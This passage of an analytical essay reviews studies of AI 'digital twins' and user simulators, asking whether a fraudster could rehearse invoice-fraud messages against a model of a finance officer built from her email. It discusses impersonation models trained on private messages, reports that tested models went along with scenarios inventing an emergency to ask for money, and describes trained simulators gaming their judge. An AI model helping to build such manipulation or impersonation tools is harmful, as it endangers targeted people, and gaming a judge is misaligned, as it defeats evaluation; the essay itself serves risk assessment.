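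The Baltimore survey gives a more favourable result for groups. Bafna and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to simulate 1,271 residents and registered its predictions for 22 questions before anyone had answered them in the new survey. The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical methods. It was better still at predicting which questions would separate city residents from those in the surrounding county (0.88). But it failed to rank questions by the difference between conservatives and liberals (0.08), although that difference was small and hard to measure in the human data too.

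The simulation's estimates of the answers themselves were often far off. It estimated that 85% of residents walked somewhere a few times a week, but the true figure was 16%. Bafna and colleagues could not check the predictions person by person, because a fresh sample of residents answered the new questions.

They tested something closer to the previous section's crowd model than to a model of Helen. If the ability to rank survey questions carries over to ranking messages, which they did not test, an attacker could learn a good deal about what works on finance officers in general without reading any of Helen's mail.

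### Would richer data or better models help?

Many people expect digital twins to improve. Simile, a start-up based on Park's work, has raised $100 million. Even the Pew Research Center, which insists on interviewing real people, accepts that AI may get better at imitating their answers.

A long interview may capture things that a questionnaire misses, but the mega-study did not use interviews, so it can't show whether they would improve the twins. Its results do suggest that more of the same kind of data would help little. Summaries a tenth of the length of the full records worked about as well. Peng and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a standard statistical method based on decision trees, on the same records together with up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and other people's answers still stayed below 0.29. The twins did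 about as well as XGBoost trained on 180 people, even though they had seen no answers to the question. But if direct training extracts so little from the records, they may contain little more that would improve predictions.

The relevance of the data may matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma predicted people's answers to personality questions, a selection of closely related answers worked nearly as well as the full record, and occasionally better. By analogy, fifty of Helen's past decisions about unusual payments might be more useful to a thief than five hundred answers about her character. Models built from private messages may have that advantage over models built from surveys.

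Newer models have so far improved results less than one might expect. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did significantly better than GPT-4.1. They got their best correlation, 0.232, by making GPT-4.1's answers less random. In Zhang and Ma's comparison, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced more human biases than its two predecessors but was slightly less accurate. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that neither more data nor bigger models helped in four polling experiments. Their twins came within about two points of a real poll on presidential approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on less familiar questions. They published this with Verasight, a polling firm that benefits if human respondents remain necessary, but their result agrees with those of the other studies.

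Much stronger models have appeared since most of these tests. They may do better, but a model that reasons better could also be worse at reproducing Helen's mistakes.

Training on human behaviour seems a more direct remedy, but it has brought limited gains in these studies. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama model trained on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Digital twins built on Centaur were more accurate than those built on the original Llama, but less accurate than those built on GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues caution that Centaur had learned to answer single questions, not long surveys, and had no training in using a personal profile. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers, without a significant improvement. In Baltimore, Bafna and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped mainly to predict which questions would divide opinion, though they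 trained each model on only 85 people.

All of this training taught the models about people in general. An attacker with enough data on one person could train a model on that data alone, though none of these studies tested this.

### Standing views and reactions to pressure

Surveys can show whether a model captures a person's standing views, such as how far she trusts strangers, what she thinks of surcharges, or how much risk she will accept. An attacker could use this knowledge to choose a topic or tone. But the mega-study suggests that a few demographic details would give him most of this knowledge, and those are much easier to find than a psychological record.

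A survey answer reveals much less about how someone reacts to pressure. The participants had time to think, risked nothing by their answers, and faced nobody who was trying to get something out of them. Helen would read the thief's request between other tasks, perhaps believing that a supplier was waiting for its money. Predicting her opinion of invoice fraud, even accurately, would not show whether she would stop to make a phone call. A test of fixed opinions also does not show whether a model can follow someone who is changing their mind, which HugAgent, a benchmark of belief change, is meant to measure.

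One of the mega-study's experiments came a little closer to testing influence. People and their twins wrote about feeling grateful or about lacking control, then reported how they felt. The twins' reported feelings shifted more than the people's. If the same holds for emotional appeals in general, a thief who rehearses on such a twin will overrate those appeals, and may send Helen a desperate plea when a dull note about a changed account would have worked better.

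## Models built from message archives and fine-tuning

Attackers are more likely to have their target's messages than a two-hour interview with her or her answers to 500 survey questions, which few will have. The messages record how she answered real requests, including the ones she turned down.

Message archives also have gaps. Wellyanto and colleagues built a model of one of their co-authors from 434,085 messages, but the messages rarely mentioned basic facts about his life, presumably because his friends already knew them. His manner also changed depending on whom he was writing to. An early version trained only on WhatsApp, where he wrote to his family, was polite and reserved, while one trained only on Tinder was aggressively flirtatious. The thief targeting Helen would therefore want a model that reflects how she answers suppliers rather than how she jokes with colleagues.

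### How retrieval and adapters use an archive

The prototype that Wellyanto and colleagues tested split the archive into 500-token chunks (a token is a word or part of one). It turned each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. For each new message, it did the same with the current chat, found the 50 most similar chunks and added them to the prompt. These chunks made up about 25,000 of the prompt's 31,000 tokens, and each reply cost 3.9 cents.

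Searching messages by similarity can return one on the right subject from the wrong year. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) found in *IMPersona* that this kind of search often returned disjointed or outdated memories, so they added layers of summaries. A language model condensed conversations into memories, grouped related memories into broader ones, and drew general patterns from those. During a chat, another model started from the general patterns and opened the relevant ones to find the underlying details.

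An adapter learns from the same archive in a different form. Each training example pairs a conversation up to some point with the reply that the person actually sent, and training adjusts the adapter so that the model gives that reply a higher probability. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the low-rank correction BA that per-user adapters commonly use. If a layer's input is a list of numbers x, its output h, leaving out the scaling factor, becomes

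h = (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

In GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, one such W is 12,288 by 12,288. At rank 4, A and B together have 98,304 weights, one for every 1,536 in W. A reduces the input to four numbers, and B expands them back to 12,288, so the adapter can respond to only four features of the input at that point in the model, however much the archive contains. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model.

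Hu and colleagues adapted two weight matrices in each layer. Their adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model itself. A company could keep a hundred adapted versions in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, and switch between them by subtracting one adapter's BA from the weights W and adding another's.

Builders have another reason to train so few weights. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Individual Turing Test* that retraining all the weights on one person's messages made their model substantially worse. Shi and colleagues noticed that it made their model change the subject at random more often.

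Sui and colleagues point out that a fitted adapter stays the same for all of a user's queries, while the retrieved passages change with each question. The adapter therefore probably learns what is constant in a person's writing, such as length, punctuation and tone, and retrieval supplies what the person said about a given subject.

### Friends and strangers as judges

Guo and colleagues found roughly this pattern. A volunteer gave them 72,652 private messages spanning more than ten years and answered 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions. Five versions of a small language model answered the same questions. One had only an adapter, two had only retrieval or a similar memory system, and two combined an adapter with one of these memory systems. Twelve judges then ranked the six answers to each question by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven had been friends with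 the volunteer for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had read a short profile of the volunteer's education, work and demographic details.

The friends ranked the volunteer's real answer first most often, and it clearly beat the best simulation (p = 0.006). The strangers significantly preferred one memory-based model's answers to the volunteer's own. They could judge only whether an answer suited someone with that profile, and a model can produce such an answer without accurately imitating the volunteer.

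Among the friends, the combined versions did best, followed by the adapter alone. The adapter helped most with everyday chat, while retrieval and memory helped more with opinions. When asked to choose between big cities and small towns, the volunteer chose big cities, but the adapter-only model replied that it was a tough one and asked the question back. When asked about films, the adapter version named mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval version named action and fantasy, and a combined version named mostly science fiction. All three answers sound natural, but an attacker wanting to open with a remark about films would need to know which was true.

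Results improved with more message history up to about eight years, then levelled off and fell slightly, perhaps because the person had changed since writing the older messages. This comparison counted words shared with the real replies and did not use the friends' judgements.

Shi and colleagues tested imitation in live conversation. They had 114 people chat for three minutes at a time with someone they knew or with a model of that person. Twelve people supplied their messages for the models.

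| Who was answering | Taken for the real person |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a sample chat and memories | 25% |
| Small model tuned on 500 examples, with memories | 25% |
| Small model tuned on 4,000 examples, with memories | 35% |
| Small model tuned on the full archive, no memories | 42% |
| Small model tuned on the full archive, with memories | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

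Fine-tuning cost less than $5 in computing, so a stranger with a modest archive could afford it. Memories added two points, which is well within the margin of error. They did make the model more convincing on personal questions, but slightly less so on general ones, because it sometimes forced remembered details into the conversation.

Judges who rarely texted the person were easier to fool, even if they were siblings or close friends. Judges who asked about current events or the other party's surroundings reliably identified the models. Such questions are a useful defence against a chatbot impersonating someone, but they don't hinder rehearsal, because the attacker already knows he is talking to a model.

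Wellyanto and colleagues used a stricter test, the Personal Imitation Game, in which the system competes with a human impostor. An interrogator who knew the target author chatted with two players and had to decide which one was the author. Interrogators chose the system over a friend pretending to be the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system played against the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20.

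Coin tosses would give results at least this lopsided about a third of the time in the first case (p = 0.34) and a quarter of the time in the second (p = 0.26). The study therefore doesn't establish that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that it does worse than the author himself. The game is hard even without a machine. In an earlier study with only human players, interrogators found the right person in 17 of 30 rounds. In the final rounds, the author also had to answer two chats at once, and his friends had already seen the system's messages.

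It is also unclear how much the archive contributed, because nobody tested the same system without it. The author had also given the system a 2,400-word autobiography, a description of his writing style and the results of a 120-question personality test. A thief would have to do without these or guess them from the messages.

The interrogators' comments are more informative than the scores. The system used too many emojis, repeated one greeting in the same format three times, and started a conversation with a catchphrase that the author usually saves for the end. It also didn't respond when one participant called it incompetent, though he was sure the author would have objected.

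For an attacker, the missing objections matter much more than the emojis. The real Helen may object only when somebody tries to rush her, and a model that never objects would then rank a pushy message far too high. Wellyanto and colleagues suspect that the problem came partly from their prompt, which included an instruction to stay on topic. They also used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old.

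### Predicting votes in Congress

Politicians' posts are public, and their votes give researchers something to predict besides wording. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected over 3 million posts by 1,171 members, going back to 2011. They first tested style by having an 8-billion-parameter Llama model complete 100 posts for each of 100 members from the posts' opening words. They then used a statistical classifier to try to distinguish the completions from real posts. On their scale, 0 means the classifier can't separate the two sets.

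A generic prompt scored 0.57 on average, and adding the member's name lowered this to 0.49. Adding one similar earlier post lowered it further, to 0.24. Two samples of a member's real posts scored 0.10 against each other. For 16 of the 100 members, the model's posts were as hard to tell apart from the member's real posts as two samples of real posts were from each other. The search for a similar post gave the model some advantage, because it used the full text of the real post that the model was about to complete.

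Helm and colleagues wrote 20 questions about each bill and had the model answer them as each member. They placed the members on a map by how similar their answers were, then predicted each member's vote from the known votes of the nearest members on the same bill. The median accuracy over 13 bills was 87%, compared with 88% for guessing that each member votes with the majority of their party.

On most bills, then, using millions of posts predicted votes no better than using each member's party alone. The twins did better on bills where party was a poor guide, though Helm and colleagues reported the best of five settings for each bill, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. The model's training data may also have included a good deal about these politicians, whom the prompt named, but it would include nothing about Helen.

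Helm and colleagues used a second measure to identify senators who might break with their party. After a bill passed the House, they gave each senator a "flip score", which was higher the closer the senator was on the map to a House member of the same party who had crossed party lines. Over four bills, the fitted share of senators who crossed party lines rose from about 10% at the lowest scores to about 32% at the highest. Some of this rise may reflect how divided the party was, because a senator in a badly split party is nearly always close to a House member who crossed.

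Helm and colleagues suggest that activists and lobbyists could use the score to decide which senators to contact. The score doesn't compare two arguments put to the same senator, as rehearsal would.

### Training models to pass for people

Most language models have learned to be helpful assistants, which makes them wordy and agreeable when they play anyone else. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained this habit out of a small model. A larger model acted as judge. It saw a user's earlier messages, the user's real reply and the small model's attempt, and gave a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the attempt is). The small model then learned to raise the reward

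reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 prevents a form of over-optimisation seen in early experiments, in which the model learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones.

This method trains one model for everybody and describes the individual in the prompt, using a block of their past messages and a short description. The operator can then simulate a new person without further training. Human judges who had read a user's history picked the model's reply over the real one 57% of the time in chats with AI assistants and 50% of the time on Reddit. The judges were strangers to the users, though, and friends might have been much harder to fool.

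The replies passed as the user's but did not say what the user had said. In one comparison, an AI judge scored how closely the content of the trained model's replies matched that of the real ones, and gave it about 5% for chats and 3% for Reddit. Training a model directly to match content did not make it significantly more convincing to an AI judge. Wang and colleagues conclude that sounding like the user and matching what the user says are separate abilities. They also argue that a person could say many different things in the same situation, so a mismatch is not always an error. That is a fair defence for a conversation simulator, but the thief needs to know whether Helen will approve the payment, and it does not help him to learn that she might plausibly do either.

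Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODYSSIM*, tried to build a general model of human behaviour. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, including Reddit threads, film dialogue and psychology experiments. They then trained specialist versions on 23 tasks and taught a single model to copy the specialists' best answers. This model averaged 64.6 across the 23 tasks and came first or joint first on eight. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the much larger models in the comparison, averaged 65.5.

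Zhou and colleagues compared how simulated and real customers reacted to an AI agent in 165 simulated customer-service tasks, a setting the model had not trained on. The model scored 93.2 for how closely its reactions resembled those of real customers, and real people scored 93.5. On TwinVoice, a benchmark for digital twins, it scored 68, compared with 86 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhou and colleagues warn that simulating average behaviour better does not mean simulating any particular population better.

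OdysSim is therefore mainly an advance in modelling people in general. This could still help an attacker, because most of what makes a message work may be common to everyone. It might also give him a more natural starting point than a polite assistant when he adds Helen's data. But its training also led to over-optimisation. In one task, some versions tried to sway the judge by inserting claims mid-conversation that their relationship score should be perfect. In another, their replies shrank to "I'm fine", which left the judge few mistakes to count. Zhou and colleagues largely fixed both problems, but only because they were monitoring the outputs as well as the scores.

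### Voice and decisions

Suppose a thief writing as Dan asks Helen to approve a payment, and she replies either "Hi Dan, all done, H" or "Hi Dan, please ring me, H". Both replies sound like her, but the thief gets paid only if she sends the first. Friends who judge a model of Helen by its writing style might rate it highly even if it chose the wrong reply every time.

Fine-tuning has a similar weakness. It trains the model to predict every word of a person's replies, but in most replies only a few words express the decision. A model can improve a great deal by learning someone's greetings, punctuation and usual length, and still predict poorly when she will say no.

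Helen might also ignore the message. *PsyMemBehav* (2026) makes this point about social media, where simulating an account means predicting how it writes, whom it answers, and whether it replies, reposts, likes or does nothing. Imitation tests mostly don't check whether a model can predict that someone won't reply, because they compare one reply with another.

Fine-tuning looks less effective in tests of what people choose. In *Personas within Parameters*, Thakur, Agrawal and Mukund (2025) predicted how 200 people had rated films from one to five stars. They thought that an adapter for every user would need too many weights in a service with millions of users, so they sorted people into four groups and trained one adapter for each. The group adapters had a root-mean-square error of 1.17 stars, compared with 1.15 for a single adapter trained on more data from all the groups and 1.16 for a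 larger model that had no extra training and saw only a written profile of each person. Ratings reveal less about a person than messages do, and the tuned model was small, but training on past choices was hardly more accurate than describing the person in the prompt.

A model that captures only how Helen writes is more dangerous to her colleagues than to her, since they might act on a message that seems to come from her. Shi and colleagues report that every model they tested eventually went along with impersonation scenarios of this kind, such as inventing an emergency to ask for money. Unlike rehearsal, impersonation requires the model to fool other people.

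Researchers could use a volunteer's archive to test directly whether a model refuses what the volunteer would refuse. They could withhold from the model some of the requests the volunteer received, have it predict which ones the volunteer refused or ignored, and compare its accuracy with that of guesses based on how most people respond. None of these studies of private messages ran this test.

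## Whether simulated people change their minds as real people do

The most direct way to check a rehearsal is to give a person and a model of that person the same argument, headline or sales pitch and compare their reactions. Several research teams have done something like this. Most gave their models only a short profile of each person, far less than six years of mail, but their results show which mistakes a simulated Helen would likely make.

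### Belief measured after every message

Moore and colleagues asked people what they believed during a persuasive conversation, as well as before and after it as most persuasion studies do. They used their system, PersuasionTrace, to run 255 conversations, each with a different American recruited online. Participants began by rating a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argued against the side they leaned towards, usually for four turns, and they rated the claim again after each of its messages. Some participants brought a real decision of their own instead, such as whether to leave their job for a less stressful one.

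GPT-5 shifted beliefs more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, but the size of the shift varied greatly from person to person. Moore and colleagues sorted 84 participants by how their ratings moved. One group of 44 ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average, while the other 40 ended about 44 points closer. Those who moved did so mostly at the start and later drifted part of the way back. The thief would want to know whether Helen is one of the people who barely move before he considers which wording suits her best.

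Messages that relied on authority were associated with slightly smaller shifts in opinion, both in 32 of these rounds and in 750 debates from an earlier study. This is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the message styles at random.

Researchers usually simulate the target by telling a language model to play someone with a given opinion. Moore and colleagues compared this plain target with one built around a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs linked by probabilities, so that a change in one belief changes the others. In the network for the claim about social media, for example, one belief might be that short videos reduce people's attention span. They used 27 networks, with three or four beliefs each on average. Every message from the persuader goes through three stages:

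1. A language model splits the message into separate points. It scores each point by how strongly it supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it concerns, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. A fixed rule treats each point as a small piece of evidence and raises or lowers the probabilities of the beliefs concerned. Relevant points count for more, and so do points in the style to which this target is susceptible.
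3. A language model writes the target's reply, based on the updated beliefs and the conversation so far.

The second stage accounts for the difference. In a plain target, the same language model writes the reply and determines how far the target has been convinced, so its tendency to agree affects both. In the Bayesian target, the model can write an agreeable reply without changing the underlying belief.

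Moore and colleagues also tested a third kind of target, a language model with a description of the network in its prompt but no fixed rule.

| Target | Human-likeness (0–100) | Replay error | Rank of bare assertion among six persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 | 0.1507 | not tested |
| Bayesian network | 81.3 | 0.1429 | 6th |
| Plain language model | 64.7 | 0.1454 | 2nd |
| Language model with network in prompt | 64.2 | 0.1450 | 1st |

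The human-likeness scores come from an AI judge that read 50 rounds of each kind, including the belief ratings. The small difference between the Bayesian target and real people could be due to chance, while both language-model targets scored clearly worse. But a reaction can look human without matching how a particular person would react.

Replay error comes closer to testing whether simulated people change their minds as real people do. For one claim, 76 people reported all their related beliefs before and after the conversation. Moore and colleagues started each simulated target with beliefs similar to a real person's, then measured how far its final beliefs were from that person's. The three simulated targets were almost equally accurate, and Moore and colleagues treat the Bayesian target's small lead as only a pilot result.

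Another real person with similar starting beliefs was a slightly worse predictor than any of the simulations. This is probably because people who start with similar beliefs end up with different ones, and a guess near the middle is closer on average than one randomly chosen person's result. A simulated target can therefore do well on this measure without reflecting anything that sets an individual apart.

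The last column of the table shows a more serious problem for an attacker. Moore and colleagues compared five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a persuader that only repeated every turn that the claim was true or that it was false. This bare assertion was more persuasive than four of the five models with the plain target, and more persuasive than all five with the target that had the network in its prompt. In one matched pair of conversations about internet censorship, the plain target moved by 0.3 points in response to GPT-5's arguments and by 89 points in response to bare assertion. Bare assertion was the least persuasive only with the Bayesian target.

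Nobody tried bare assertion on the human participants, so the Bayesian ranking is plausible but unconfirmed. If the ranking is right, someone rehearsing on a plain target could over-optimise almost at once, because he could find a message that exploits the model's tendency to agree without a long search.

The language-model targets were also easier to persuade towards one side of a question than the other. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, the target with the network in its prompt moved from 1% to 93% agreement when the persuader argued in favour, but stayed at 99% when the persuader argued against. The average gap between the two sides was 15 points for the plain target, 24 for the one with the network in its prompt, and 8 for the Bayesian one. The thief wants Helen to skip a check that most AI assistants would probably recommend, so this bias might even make the simulated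 Helen harder to persuade than the real one.

The Bayesian target isn't a ready-made model of Helen either, because it needs a separate network for each claim and leaves out trust and personal relationships. That omission matters because whether Helen pays may depend mostly on how well she knows the supplier.

### Predicting one person's change of view

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict individual people's beliefs and responses. The researchers asked people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (rules about what may be built where), and kept 54 of more than 120 participants after quality checks. Each person filled in a questionnaire and answered 8 to 20 questions from an interviewing chatbot. The models received parts of this record and had to predict the person's current beliefs and how the person would respond to a new situation, such as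 a rule that camera footage would be kept for only two days.

| Source of the prediction | Current beliefs | Beliefs in a new situation |
|---|---|---|
| The same person two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Random answer | 51.9% | 43.1% |

The last column uses a lenient standard, because it counts answers as matches if they are within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. The figures for people's own consistency come from only 13 participants.

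Always giving the most common answer is a better baseline than chance. On current beliefs, the best model closed about 62% of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency, but in new situations the best model closed only about 38%.

The models had particular trouble predicting whether a view would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about this 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss, but it predicted the direction of a change correctly 89% of the time. The thief already knows which direction he wants, so he needs the model to predict whether Helen will change her view.

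When Li and colleagues' models were wrong, they tended to predict no change, whereas Moore's plain targets changed their minds too readily. The difference may come from the task. In a conversation, language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. Nobody argued with Li and colleagues' models, which only had to fill in a rating given the person's earlier answers, so they may have defaulted to repeating those answers.

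Personal data helped much more than it did in the Columbia mega-study. In new situations, GPT-4o's accuracy was 63% with the person's own record and 40% with demographic details alone. With another participant's record it was 39%, so the improvement came from information about the right person, not just from more text. But when the record covered a different subject, accuracy fell to 45%. What Helen wrote about payments might therefore help a model predict how she handles a payment request, but what she wrote about the office move probably wouldn't.

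Longer interview extracts on the same subject didn't help with predictions for new situations either, changing them by no more than 1 point. They improved predictions of current beliefs by up to about 5 points, though that could be chance. In some tests, a longer extract made the model more confident in a wrong answer.

In all of this, participants were predicting how a hypothetical rule would affect their own opinion, and nobody tried to persuade them.

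*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) measured actual changes in people's views. In the study, 391 people in the UK gave their views on discussion topics, read Reddit comments, and gave their views again. Six models then simulated each participant. Given a participant's real starting view, five of the six models showed no overall lean in either direction. When the models generated the starting view themselves, they got it wrong, and the changes they simulated were also unreliable.

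The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. This fits the split in Moore's data, where many people kept their views and others changed theirs a lot. A model that shifts every simulated person's view slightly could match the average change and still be wrong about almost every individual.

All six models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing they were. This result is the strongest evidence in these studies against rehearsal, because the attacker wants a model that can rank messages. If it can't, testing a thousand candidates helps him no more than testing ten.

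*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) describes digital twins designed for a similar task. Each twin receives a participant's details, up to seven earlier messages, and the participant's ratings of them, then predicts the participant's rating of a new message. Even an accurate twin would predict only what someone thinks of a message, and people can rate a leaflet about smoking as very helpful and still go on smoking.

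### Following the group

Persuaders often mention what other people think. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) tested how simulated people respond to such information. In the original experiment, participants rated a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. Proma and colleagues used 12 open models to make digital twins of 341 of these participants, based on demographic details and a personality test, and showed each twin the ratings its human counterpart had seen.

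The twins changed their ratings more than people did, and how much a twin changed was only weakly related to how much its human counterpart changed. To measure conformity, Proma and colleagues correlated each change with the distance between the first rating and the group's average rating. This correlation was about 0.32 for people and averaged 0.47 for the six models that do not reason step by step before answering. Of all 12 models, 11 were more conformist than the people.

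These twins were given very little information about their originals, and most of the models were small. A twin built from someone's messages might better reflect how independent that person is. But a thief rehearsing on a twin like these would overestimate how well a line such as "the other regional offices have already switched" would work on the real person.

### Effects that appear only in the simulation

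Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether rewording headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel, would make conservative readers trust them. In their first study, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". The researchers showed ten headlines to 176 Republicans, some in the original wording and some softened. They then created 176 simulated readers, each with one participant's age, gender, race, questionnaire scores and familiarity with each headline.

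The milder words had no detectable effect on real people. Their trust rose by 0.05 on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance. The simulated readers' trust rose by 0.27, and they also found the headlines less biased, more complete and more worth considering. Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five other models, including GPT-5, and all of them showed the same effects.

In the second study, o3-mini changed how the headlines framed the issue, and this time people responded. Among conservatives, trust rose by 0.37 points in real people and 0.54 in simulated ones. The sense that the headline told the whole story rose by 0.15 in real people and 0.50 in simulated ones. The simulation predicted the direction correctly but exaggerated the effect, more for some outcomes than for others.

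The simulation was also wrong about who would respond. Real people with little trust in the media responded most, and strength of political identity made no difference, although all six models predicted stronger effects among people with a strong political identity. Three models also wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly to the new versions. Real readers' trust in a headline depended heavily on whether they had already come across the topic in the news, but this hardly affected the simulated readers, even though each had been told which topics were familiar.

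Feroz and Kunst cite a larger comparison by Cui, Li and Zhou, who reran 156 psychology experiments with three language models. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, which are effects on people in general. They reproduced only 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which an effect depends on something else, such as the person's character. A person-specific effect is an interaction between the message and the person, so a personal user model has to reproduce the kind of effect that these models reproduced less often.

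### Customers who say no

Experiments like these ask for opinions, and participants lose nothing by giving them. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) compared simulated people with customers who were deciding whether to spend their own money. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children, and they talked to a Chinese matchmaking service's AI sales agent. Of the 2,790 conversations Chen had, 793 ended in a payment.

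He stopped each conversation in his sample at three points and gave a language model everything said so far, along with a profile of the family, such as the child's age and occupation and where the parent lived. The model wrote the parent's next message. A second language model then placed both this message and the real one on a five-step scale:

resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3), deciding (4)

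Simulated messages were closer to a purchase than the real ones, by an average of 0.09 steps for parents who eventually paid and 0.40 steps for those who never did. The real non-buyers were resisting in 25% of their messages and the simulated ones in 13.5%, while the share who were considering the offer rose from 22% to 40%. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" The simulation made parents who were leaving look as if they were still considering the offer, but it didn't add buyers, since the share who were about to decide stayed at 4.3%.

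The error also depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a neutral question, real and simulated customers reacted similarly. After a sales pitch, 45% of the real customers were considering the offer, compared with 75% of the simulated ones. When the agent pressed for a decision, 19% of the real customers resisted, but only 11% of the simulated ones did. Someone who chose sales tactics based on these simulated reactions would pitch and press for decisions too often.

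Chen tried to correct this by telling the model that it could lose interest, answer curtly or not reply. This nearly removed the average error, but the model became more resistant whether it was simulating a buyer or a non-buyer, so it now underestimated the interest of people who went on to pay. The difference in error between non-buyers and buyers hardly changed, from 0.30 steps to 0.29, so the instruction did little to help the model predict who would refuse.

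Chen attributes this to the training that makes language models helpful assistants, which includes very few examples of people gradually losing interest. The same pattern appeared when he used another company's model, first as the customer and then as the judge. However, both judges were language models, and Chinese parents may refuse less directly than other customers. He also compared only messages that customers sent, so anyone who stopped answering dropped out of the comparison at that point, and the real gap may be larger than he measured.

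His simulated customers were based only on this family profile and one conversation. Helen's mail also shows how she has refused other people, and a model that learned from those refusals might do better.

### Predicting whole audiences

Language models seem considerably better when they only have to predict an audience's overall reaction. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, and many of these tests only require the model to pick which of two versions will do better.

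In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used headline tests from the website Upworthy, which had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. When asked to pick the more-clicked headline in 2,892 pairs with a clear winner, a small model with 8 billion parameters was right 53.7% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time. After training on clicks from earlier tests, the small model reached 86.5%, and a model less than a tenth of its size reached 83.2%.

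Records of what people did thus helped more than a stronger model did. The untrained small model was biased toward headlines with a question mark, which readers clicked less often, and training on the clicks corrected this. An attacker with many recorded reactions to earlier messages could presumably benefit similarly, and a model that small would run on his own computer. But the records contained no information about individual readers, so the trained model predicts what works on an audience. An attacker who used it on Helen would be using a crowd model.

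Jung and An also tried adding personal data. Given a reader's past clicks, Claude Sonnet correctly predicted which news article the reader would choose in 38% of cases, compared with 29% without that history and 22% by chance. A reader's history shows which subjects interest them, which could help an attacker choose a topic but wouldn't necessarily help the attacker choose between two versions of the same request.

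Companies also want to know which version of a web page or advertisement will win an A/B test before they run it. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated 40 such tests from an online shop, using 935 personas based on shoppers' behaviour. Its best method predicted the winner in 75% of tests measured by clicks and 80% of those measured by subscriptions.

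Those results came from showing each simulated shopper both versions and asking for a rating of each. When the shopper saw one version at a time, accuracy fell to between 40% and 45%, no better than guessing. An attacker who scores his candidates one by one, as in the simplest form of the rehearsal loop, might learn nothing. But there were only 20 tests of each kind, and Benomar and colleagues had left out tests without a clear result.

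More personal detail doesn't always improve such predictions. In *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted clicks on a real advertising campaign for a jelly product in five groups of shoppers. Profiles with only age, sex, income and similar details gave smaller errors than profiles that added personality and occupation. Simulated shoppers tend to click too often unless they are reminded that most people ignore advertisements.

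The best version's predictions of the number of clicks were off by 26% on average. Some of its accuracy came from a hint it was given that younger adults ignore advertisements more than older ones, which was broadly true in this campaign. The data cover one product and one week, which is too little to tell how well the method would work elsewhere.

People talking in a group are harder to simulate than separate shoppers. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, repeated three foreign-policy experiments with simulated participants. One tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost, and another whether they reject a proposal because it comes from an adversary. Simulated individuals reproduced the human result in all three. In simulated groups, the effect went in the same direction as in human groups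 in five of six comparisons. Chance alone would produce at least five matches about 11% of the time, and the model's training data may also have included descriptions of these well-known biases.

Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments are worth testing on people. This makes sense for a researcher, who can discard a bad prediction after the real experiment, but the thief has no such experiment to check predictions against.

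### Which way the errors would push an attacker

Excess agreement doesn't change the ranking of the thief's messages if it is equal for all of them, but in these studies it was uneven. It was greatest when someone made a pitch, pressed for a decision, repeated a claim or mentioned what others thought. A thief who trusted such a model would tend to choose a message that insists on payment today and says a colleague has already approved it. Fraud training commonly warns finance staff about this kind of message, so the error could make Helen more likely to pick up the phone. A persuader trained on such targets could learn to favor the same tactics.

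Inflated effects would usually harm the attacker less. If softer wording makes a difference only in the simulation, the version he sends works about as well as the one he rejected, and he has wasted a little computing time. The greater danger is that, because of the simulated gain, he attempts a fraud he would otherwise have thought too risky.

Errors about who responds are more serious, because they remove the reason for building a personal user model. A model that links Helen's traits to the wrong reactions can make the thief pass over the message that works best on finance officers in general. He would then do better to ignore her mail and use a crowd model.

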